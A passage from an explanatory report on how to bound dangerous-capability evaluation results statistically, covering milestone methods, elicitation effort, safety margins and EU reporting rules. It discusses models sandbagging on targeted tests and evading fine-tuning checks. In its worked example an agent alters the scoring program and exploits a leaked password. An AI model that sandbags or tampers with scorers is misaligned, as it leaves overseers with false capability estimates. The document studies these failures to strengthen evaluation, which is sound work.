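A procedure with a success rate at the 3% limit has, by definition, a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row, so it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 100 attempts. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker who makes 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, evaluators would need about 5,840 attempts without a success. For at most a 1% chance, they would need about 29,800.

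A scorer that rejects correct work can make the upper limit too low. If it accepts only 80% of real successes, 100 recorded failures give a limit of 3.7% instead of 3.0%. Accepting wrong answers can make a lower bound too high, but it can't make the upper limit too low.

Failures with a common cause also weaken the limit. In the earlier example of attempts in batches of ten, 100 attempts carried about as much information as 27 independent ones, which would raise the upper limit from 3% to about 10%. Evaluators normally measure this correlation from how the results vary, but they can't when every result is a failure, so they have to judge from the design of the test whether a single fault could have spoiled many attempts.

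### A limit on the procedures tested

The limit applies only to the procedure the evaluators ran, however many attempts fail. If evaluators had run Mythos Preview on the 32-step network attack 100 times with a cap of 10 million tokens and seen only failures, their 3% limit would have been correct for that cap, even though the model sometimes succeeds with a larger one. METR (2026) notes that a score at one fixed level of spending becomes less useful when scores keep rising with spending even at high levels.

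Dividing a fixed number of attempts among more procedures covers more possibilities but leaves less evidence about each one. Suppose evaluators run 20 procedures five times each and see 100 failures. At 95% confidence, the average success rate of the 20 procedures is at most 3%, but the limit for the best of them is 45%, because it was run only five times. Evaluators don't have to correct the 45% for the number of procedures, because if the best one had a higher success rate, all five of its attempts would fail less than 5% of the time.

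The same is true across tasks. One failure at each of 50 tasks puts an upper bound of about 6% on the average success rate across them, but the model might still have a 95% success rate on one task and no chance on the other 49.

None of these figures limits the attainable success rate, A, because a procedure that nobody tried may do better than all of them.

### Two methods for rare successes on long tasks

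If an agent succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, evaluators need 10,000 attempts on average to see a success, and each attempt at a long task may take hours. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) introduced two ways to estimate such low rates with far fewer runs. Both methods are now mainly of historical interest, but their errors show what can go wrong when evaluators infer a low success rate from parts of a task.

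The milestone method divides a task into steps that the agent must complete in a fixed order. For each step, evaluators start the agent from a state in which the earlier steps are already done and measure how often it completes the step. They multiply these rates to estimate how often the agent would complete the whole task. If it completes each of two steps one time in 20, the estimate is one in 400.

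With 100 full runs of that task, the chance of seeing no success is 78%, and about 95 runs will end at the first step and give no information about the second. Running each step 100 times takes about the same resources and gives evidence about both. In a simulation of this example, the variance of the milestone estimate was 9.5 times lower.

Phuong and colleagues turned to human experts when the agent made no progress on a milestone. In the expert best-of-N method, the model proposes N possible actions at each point, and a program sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first action that seems likely to help. If the expert picks number i on the list, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by

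1 / [i(i + 1)]

The factor is 1/2 for the top action, 1/6 for the next and 1/12 for the one after that. The idea is that an agent needing more help from the expert is less likely to succeed alone.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on ten tasks that agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o could sometimes complete, so that it could compare the estimates with real success rates. It used 100 full runs of each task and 100 runs of each milestone. For the expert method, it used three runs per task, with 16 proposals at each point.

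The table shows five of the tasks and the average for all ten. A full run counts as a success if its final answer was right.

| Task | Full runs | Milestone estimate | Milestone upper limit (97.5%) | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a script, run it and change it again | 3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Debug a program and use its output | 40% | 36% | 45% | 5% |
| Solve puzzles hidden in folders | 79% | 39% | 48% | 0.4% |
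| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 56% | 65% | 0.2% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 97% | 0.4% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 58% | 44% | – | 3% |

On seven of the ten tasks, the agent's success rate in full runs exceeded the milestone method's upper limit. Two of the seven exceeded it by less than two percentage points, which could be luck, but the errors on the puzzle and freon tasks are far too large to be luck.

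Most of the milestone method's error came from assuming that there is only one route to the answer. Agents often reached the right answer in other ways. On one problem, Højmark and colleagues expected the agent to work in kilometres per hour, but it used marathons per hour. When they counted a full run as a success only if the agent had also submitted every milestone correctly and in order, the method did well on nine of the ten tasks. They had chosen tasks with a natural order, so they expect larger errors on open-ended work such as fixing several bugs in a large program.

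The expert method underestimated the success rate on every task, and its estimates had little relation to the real rates. Its formula at least halves the estimate at every step, even if all of the model's proposals would work. For the task of doubling a number eight times, the estimate is therefore at most 1/256, or 0.4%, but the agent completed the task 96% of the time. Changing the formula wouldn't fully solve the problem, because adding enough trivial steps to an easy task would give it the same expert score as a hard task while barely changing its real success rate.

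The prepared states can also bias the milestone method in either direction. In an earlier post, *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, the researchers examined the script task, which the agent completed in one of 100 full runs under the strict scoring. Only seven of the 100 runs at the first milestone had succeeded, all with poor solutions. Starting the second milestone from these solutions gave an overall estimate of 0.1%, while starting it from a solution written by a person gave 4.3%. The choice of prepared state therefore changed the estimate by a factor of about 40, and one success in 100 runs is too little evidence to tell which estimate was closer.

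A milestone estimate leaves out other routes to the answer, which makes it too low, but an unusually good starting state can make it too high, so it is not a safe lower bound either.

The post proposes another method, in which the expert counts how many of the proposals would make progress and then continues from the best one. Its estimates averaged 41% across the ten tasks, compared with 46% for full runs under the strict scoring. But the method assumes that the proposals the expert rejects would never have led to success, which becomes less plausible as models get better at correcting their own mistakes. The post advises against using any of these methods except full runs for critical decisions. Only one of its ten tasks had a success rate below 20%, so it provides little direct evidence about the rare successes the methods were meant for.

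### The same failures can support very different claims

When an agent has failed every run at every milestone, evaluators may want to know how likely it is to complete the whole task if a user keeps trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that this probability depends heavily on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

In a record from Phuong and colleagues, two early Gemini models each failed ten runs at each of four milestones. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, this record supports the claim, with 97.5% confidence, that a user with a budget of up to 169 step attempts (single tries at one milestone) has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. A computer-assisted proof raises the limit to 185 step attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports the claim for only ten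 step attempts.

Suppose the agent has the same success rate at all four milestones. If that rate is 8.8%, the chance that all 40 runs fail is 2.5%, so 8.8% is the highest rate consistent with the record at this confidence level. At that rate, the chance of completing all four milestones in a row is 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600.

If failures reset the task, the agent needs four successes in a row. Such a run could end in 166 places in 169 step attempts, so the chance of completing the task is at most 166 in 16,600, or 1%. This bound is slightly higher than necessary, because the agent can start a new run only after the previous one has failed. The computer-assisted proof removes some of this excess and also checks cases in which the four success rates differ.

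If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes, with any number of failures in between. At a success rate of 8.8%, the chance of at least four successes is about 0.8% in ten step attempts and 1.2% in eleven. With 169 step attempts, it would be over 99.9%.

More testing also helps much less when the agent keeps its progress. The table gives the number of step attempts for which the risk is at most 1%, again with 97.5% confidence.

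| Failures at each of four milestones | Step attempts if failures reset the task | Step attempts if the agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the number of failures roughly halves the highest plausible success rate at each milestone. An agent that must start over after any failure is then about 16 times less likely to pass four milestones in a row, while one that keeps its progress needs only about twice as many step attempts. Many real tasks probably fall between these extremes. For example, a failed hacking attempt might get an intruder thrown off a network, but the passwords they have already copied might still work. Evaluators who don't know how much progress an attacker would keep should use the smaller budget, which assumes the attacker keeps all of it.

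Both calculations assume that the agent's chance of completing a milestone in real use is never higher than its chance from the prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and say that the test does not check it. The script task shows how the assumption could fail. If evaluators had tested the second milestone only from the agent's own poor solutions, they would have badly underestimated the agent's chance of completing it from a better starting point.

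The assumption covers the help users give the agent as well as the quality of the starting state. Users can give the agent advice, a better memory or a new scaffold, but the result holds only if none of these ever raises its chance of completing a milestone above the rate in the test. This rules out most of what elicitation is supposed to achieve, so the result doesn't show how much a better procedure could do.

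Shared causes can also make the calculation wrong, even if the average success rates are right. Suppose an agent succeeds at every milestone when the user has certain software and at none otherwise, and 8.8% of users have it. If each test run samples a new user, the success rate at each milestone will be 8.8%. The formula multiplies these rates and gives a chance of one in 16,600 that a user will complete the task in one pass, but the real chance is 8.8%.

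Finally, the agent must not be able to skip milestones or reach the goal by another route. Højmark and colleagues found that agents did this even on tasks designed to have a fixed order.

### When elicitation could bound risk from above

To turn failures into an upper bound on A, a developer has to argue that no untried procedure within the budget would do better. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what such an argument would need. It distinguishes people getting more out of a model than the evaluators did from the model itself doing better in real use than in the test.

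When the attackers are people, the developer can hire a red team to stand in for them. The team has to be at least as capable as the attackers. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which would probably have more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists who might use the model.

This comparison is valid only while conditions stay the same, so the developer has to repeat the tests as researchers publish better scaffolds and training methods. It also has to keep the model secure, since no red team can represent everyone who might work on a model after its public release. A smaller group may find something that a larger one missed, so the comparison supports a judgement about risk rather than a confidence limit.

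It is harder to rule out that a model will do better in real use than in tests. One approach is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to follow all instructions, including harmful ones. Redwood Research says that the developer would need to:

- list the ways in which the model might underperform, such as deliberate sandbagging, reluctance to cause harm, or imitating how a person would do the task when another method would work better;
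- show that helpful-only training would remove most of them, because they would also appear during that training;
- argue that any remaining ones are unlikely.

Developers can deal with a model's reluctance to cause harm relatively easily by including some harmful tasks in training. A model that sandbags only on a few important tests is a bigger problem, because training may never include a task on which it sandbags. Evaluators may still detect the sandbagging if the model does unexpectedly badly on those tests or falls below the trend set by earlier models. If the model sandbags on many tasks to look consistent, training is more likely to remove the behaviour.

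Redwood judged that models at the time could not sandbag in such a targeted way. That judgement is now old, and a developer who relies on this argument would need new evidence for each model.

The other approach is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task and then test it on separate tasks of the same kind. This can bound the model's performance if a model that underperforms on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks, the training penalises it for doing so, and the penalty removes the behaviour.

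Each condition can fail. If a developer has only ten dangerous tasks and trains on five, the model may sandbag on just one of the other five. If people write the worked examples, the model may have a better method they would never think of, so imitating the examples could lower its score. With reinforcement learning, the model might deliberately avoid its best strategies, and training can't reward strategies the model never tries. Redwood thinks people can often deal with this by suggesting strategies and checking that the model follows them.

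Developers can test the approach on models with a known hidden skill, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with password-locked models. Success with several very different kinds of hidden skill would be fairly strong evidence that the method works in general, even though these skills may be easier to elicit than ones a model hides on its own.

Redwood itself raises the more serious objection that these experiments can only show that elicitation recovers performance up to a level researchers have already seen. Researchers can't hide a skill in a model and measure its recovery unless they already know how to bring it out.

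Redwood's example is a model that can learn a new skill over a month of use. The model might have generalized this ability from tasks that lasted only days, and developers might have no practical way to train it on month-long tasks. If it then sandbagged, fine-tuning might not reveal the ability, and researchers couldn't build a test model to find out whether their methods would. Evaluators could record 1,000 failures in one-day runs and correctly conclude that the success rate in such runs is at most 0.3%, but that bound wouldn't apply to what the model could do after a month.

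## Using and reporting a lower bound

Evaluators can compare a lower limit on the attainable success rate, A, with a danger threshold, which is the level of performance at which a model would need stronger safeguards. If the limit is above the threshold and the scoring is valid, they can conclude, subject to the stated error rate, that the model has crossed it. If the limit is below the threshold, they can't tell whether the model has crossed it, because A might still be above it.

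### Three verdicts

| Verdict | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Crossed | A lower limit on A above the threshold, from successes that the evaluators have checked |
| Not shown | None: this is the verdict when the evidence for the other two is missing |
| Excluded | An upper limit on the tested procedure's success rate that stays below the threshold after an allowance for better procedures |

Evaluators need to fix the threshold before they see any results. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on it while designing the evaluation, not debating it during the test. Otherwise, evaluators who get a lower bound of 23% may convince themselves that the danger starts at 25%.

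Crossing a threshold on a test also doesn't establish that a model is dangerous. Shah and colleagues point out that nobody can ethically check whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, so evaluators use substitutes such as multiple-choice questions about making a pathogen. A lower bound can establish that the model passes the substitute test, but more elicitation attempts won't establish whether passing it makes an attack more likely.

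"Not shown" can mean anything from a thorough search that narrowly missed the threshold to an afternoon's work with one prompt. If a company or regulator treats this verdict as a sign of safety, a developer can get it by making little effort to elicit the capability. Some companies have been more cautious. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Under a policy like this, a developer who wants to avoid adding safeguards has a reason to test thoroughly.

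### Choosing the error level

A 5% error level limits false alarms but does not by itself limit missed dangers. Suppose the threshold is a 20% success rate and evaluators run their best procedure on 50 fresh tasks. At the 5% level, they need at least 16 successes for a lower limit above 20%. If the true success rate is 30%, they will get fewer than 16, and so miss the danger, 57% of the time.

At a 20% error level, they need only 13 successes and will miss the danger 22% of the time. But if the true rate is exactly 20%, the chance of a false alarm rises from 3% to 19%.

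The better level depends on how likely the danger is and how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the evaluators think there is a 10% chance that the true rate is 30% and a 90% chance that it is 20%. The looser level then leads to less expected harm if missing the danger would be more than about four times as bad as a false alarm. For a model that might help someone make a weapon, missing the danger could easily be thousands of times worse than a few weeks of unnecessary safeguards.

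Evaluators can use both levels if they decide this in advance. They might begin taking precautions when the lower bound at the 20% level passes the threshold, and publish the verdict "crossed" only when the lower bound at the 5% level does. Using more tasks reduces both kinds of mistake. With 200 tasks, they could keep the 5% level and miss a true rate of 30% less than 10% of the time.

### How much effort is enough?

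Shah and colleagues write that there is "no clear boundary about how much elicitation should be done", because someone can always find another way to improve a model's score. A cautious rule would be to put in more effort than an attacker would, after adjusting for quality. They think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of safety researchers' time, and they leave open the question of how much is enough.

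*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the documents in which twelve companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. Some of the companies promise to elicit capabilities with resources that match those of likely misusers, and one treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

It is hard to tell whether a company has kept such a promise unless it states which misusers it has in mind and how much they could spend. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks often define thresholds with subjective words like "severe" or "acceptable", and describe important actions with phrases like "may consider". The median company scored 17% on risk analysis and evaluation. These scores cover the frameworks as they stood in 2025, and measure what companies wrote down, not what they do.

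Matching a single attacker may also not be enough. METR notes that if a company releases a model widely, many users may try different ways of getting more out of it. If each of 500 users independently has a 1% chance of finding a much better scaffold, there is a 99% chance that at least one will, and that user may publish it.

METR's guidelines have a more practical stopping rule. Evaluators work on their development tasks until they have fixed all spurious failures and dealt with every other major type of failure. They can also stop after dealing with the five biggest causes of failure, if fixing those only exposes new ones. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, meaning they don't expect another team to beat their test result by much.

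A declaration like this is only as reliable as the evaluators' knowledge, so METR proposes testing it. A second team would try to beat the result, and the evaluators would later compare their projections with what people achieved. METR also suggests running the whole procedure on an older, well-understood model to see whether the score looks reasonable. When it published the guidelines in 2024, METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

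The promises and METR's proposal deal with different problems. A description of likely misusers sets the effort budget, while the declaration and the second team test how well the evaluators searched within it. The second team would be a weak test if it had a much smaller budget than the misusers or copied the first team's approach.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) adds that independent reviewers should see the elicitation report and the transcripts of individual runs. It counts fine-tuning as useful evidence of adequate elicitation, but warns that someone with better worked examples might get better performance, so it recommends setting the threshold conservatively.

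### Safety margins

A safety margin is the gap evaluators require between a measured result and the danger threshold before they treat a model as safe. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, requires a margin that accounts for possible capability improvements after the test, under-elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that might fail.

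The Code gives no formula for the size of the safety margin. Shah and colleagues describe developers setting their margins in months, or in "effective compute", which measures training resources after adjusting for better algorithms. Such a margin gives a developer time to prepare safeguards before a later model reaches the threshold. It doesn't protect against a better scaffold for the current model, which someone could publish the day after the test.

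Evaluators could best justify the size of an elicitation margin with a record of how much second teams have improved on earlier results. Suppose they have 19 such cases, with gains measured on fresh tasks, and the largest gain was 15 percentage points. If the new evaluation is no different in kind from those 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the largest gain, so the chance that a second team will gain more than 15 points this time is at most 5%.

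This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, but it does depend on the past cases resembling the new one, and a new kind of model or scaffold may not. A 15-point margin would not have covered the 36-point gap between two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Barnett and Thiergart report that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one type of software flaw on an older security benchmark, CyberSecEval 2. Shah and colleagues cite later work that used tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques to improve performance on the same benchmark by up to 20 times, which is more than any reasonable margin would have covered.

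The record also covers only what second teams found, so a margin based on it doesn't bound A itself.

### What the EU Code asks for

The Code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission could enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models from August 2026. According to the same site's *AI Act Documents*, the Code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations for the riskiest models.

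The standard of effort for signatories resembles the companies' own promises. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the relevant appendix, which requires elicitation to be at least state of the art, to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and to match the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's likely uses.

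The Code normally has developers define risk tiers by capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. A developer who puts a model below a tier is claiming the verdict "excluded" and must support it with a safety margin and an argument about better procedures.

Before release, the developer must send the EU's AI Office a report that includes:

- how it ran, scored and elicited each relevant evaluation;
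- its reasons for accepting the risk, including the safety margins;
- foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

Five samples will help officials understand a test, but they are a poor check for cheating. If 5% of runs contain a spurious success, five random runs have only a 23% chance of including one. The AI Office can ask for more, and developers must include any run that materially affects how someone would understand the risk.

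The Code could also lead to something like METR's second team. After release, developers must normally give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators who follow the agreed rules can publish their findings, usually after a delay of no more than 30 business days. This access would be particularly useful if the evaluators tried to beat the developer's published scores on fresh tasks.

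### What academic papers leave out

Academic papers often give much less detail than the Code requires. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, September 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education and other fields. It used a language model to extract the details and checked a sample against human judgements. Full texts were available for about a quarter of the papers.

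| Detail | Share of relevant full-text papers that state it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applies | 1.2% |

The share of papers that report every applicable setting rose slowly, from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in early 2026. Some papers don't clearly identify the model they tested. The audit classed 995 papers from 2025 and 2026 as testing GPT-3.5 or something older, but only 207 of them named such a model. Most of the others referred only to "ChatGPT".

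About 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. This matters most when a paper reports that "AI" failed, because readers can't tell whether the models would still fail with reasoning turned on or a tool added.

The audit also found that the median paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. The gap was about 1.3 times that between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 on a capabilities index. But for papers that didn't state an evaluation date, the audit generally assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Among papers that gave a date, the median gap was a third as large. Either the assumption exaggerates the lag, or researchers who report dates also tend to use newer models.

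Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any evaluations, so they don't know how many conclusions would change. They propose a 13-item checklist covering details such as the exact model version, evaluation date and tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a separate reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations in developers' model reports.

### A worked report

Suppose evaluators test a hypothetical model, M-2 (version of 28 August 2026), between 1 and 25 September. Each task is to break into a small simulated network. The evaluators draw 160 tasks at random from a large pool, use 60 for tuning and keep 100 for the final test. Before starting, they set an effort budget of $15,000 and nine weeks of an engineer's time, with at most $40 per attempt. They also set danger thresholds at success rates of 25%, 50% and 75%.

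They list everything they tried, including a browser tool they gave up on after 12 tasks.

| Procedure | Attempts | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt with a command line | 60 | 9 | $240 |
| Planning prompt | 60 | 13 | $360 |
| Planning prompt and browser (abandoned) | 12 | 1 | $90 |
| Planning prompt and saved notes | 60 | 17 | $600 |
| Saved notes, with the model choosing from three drafts | 60 | 19 | $1,900 |
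| Saved notes, with a cap of 5 million tokens instead of 1 million | 60 | 24 | $2,400 |
| Saved notes, after fine-tuning (cost includes training) | 60 | 18 | $3,400 |
| Final test of the chosen procedure | 100 | 34 | $4,000 |

They decided in advance to choose the procedure that solved the most tuning tasks, breaking ties in favor of the cheaper one. Under this rule, they chose the version with 5 million tokens.

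In the final test, the scorer accepted 38 of 100 attempts. Two reviewers read every transcript and found three of the 38 spurious. In two, the agent had found a password that the evaluators had left in a file by mistake, and in the third it had altered the scoring program. In another accepted attempt, an engineer had restarted a frozen machine and told the agent which server to try next. The evaluators count all four as failures, which leaves 34 successes. The reviewers found no correct work among the rejected attempts.

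The exact lower limit for 34 successes in 100 is 26%, so M-2 has crossed the 25% threshold. Without the transcript checks, the limit would have been 30%. This conclusion is fairly fragile, because if the reviewers missed two spurious successes, the correct limit would be 24%.

The effort curve comes from the same 100 attempts. The agent had solved 25 tasks by 1.25 million tokens, 30 by 2.5 million and 34 by the cap of 5 million. The curve was still rising at the cap, and 24 of the rejected attempts ended because they reached it. The evaluators therefore declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, except perhaps by raising the cap. A second team will try to beat this result in November, using 100 new tasks from the pool.

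To see whether they can exclude the higher thresholds, the evaluators count the four disputed attempts as successes, since M-2 might have solved those tasks legitimately and without help. The upper limit for 38 successes in 100 is 47%, and adding the 15-point margin from the 19 earlier evaluations raises it to 62%. They can't exclude the 50% threshold, so they report it as "not shown". They can exclude the 75% threshold, with a total error rate of at most 10%, but only for users who do no better than the earlier second teams and keep to the same budget.

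Their lower bound supports exactly this claim: "The 28 August version of M-2, using saved notes and up to 5 million tokens per attempt, solves at least 26% of tasks from this pool without human help. Our method sets this figure too high at most 5% of the time, provided our reviewers found every spurious success."
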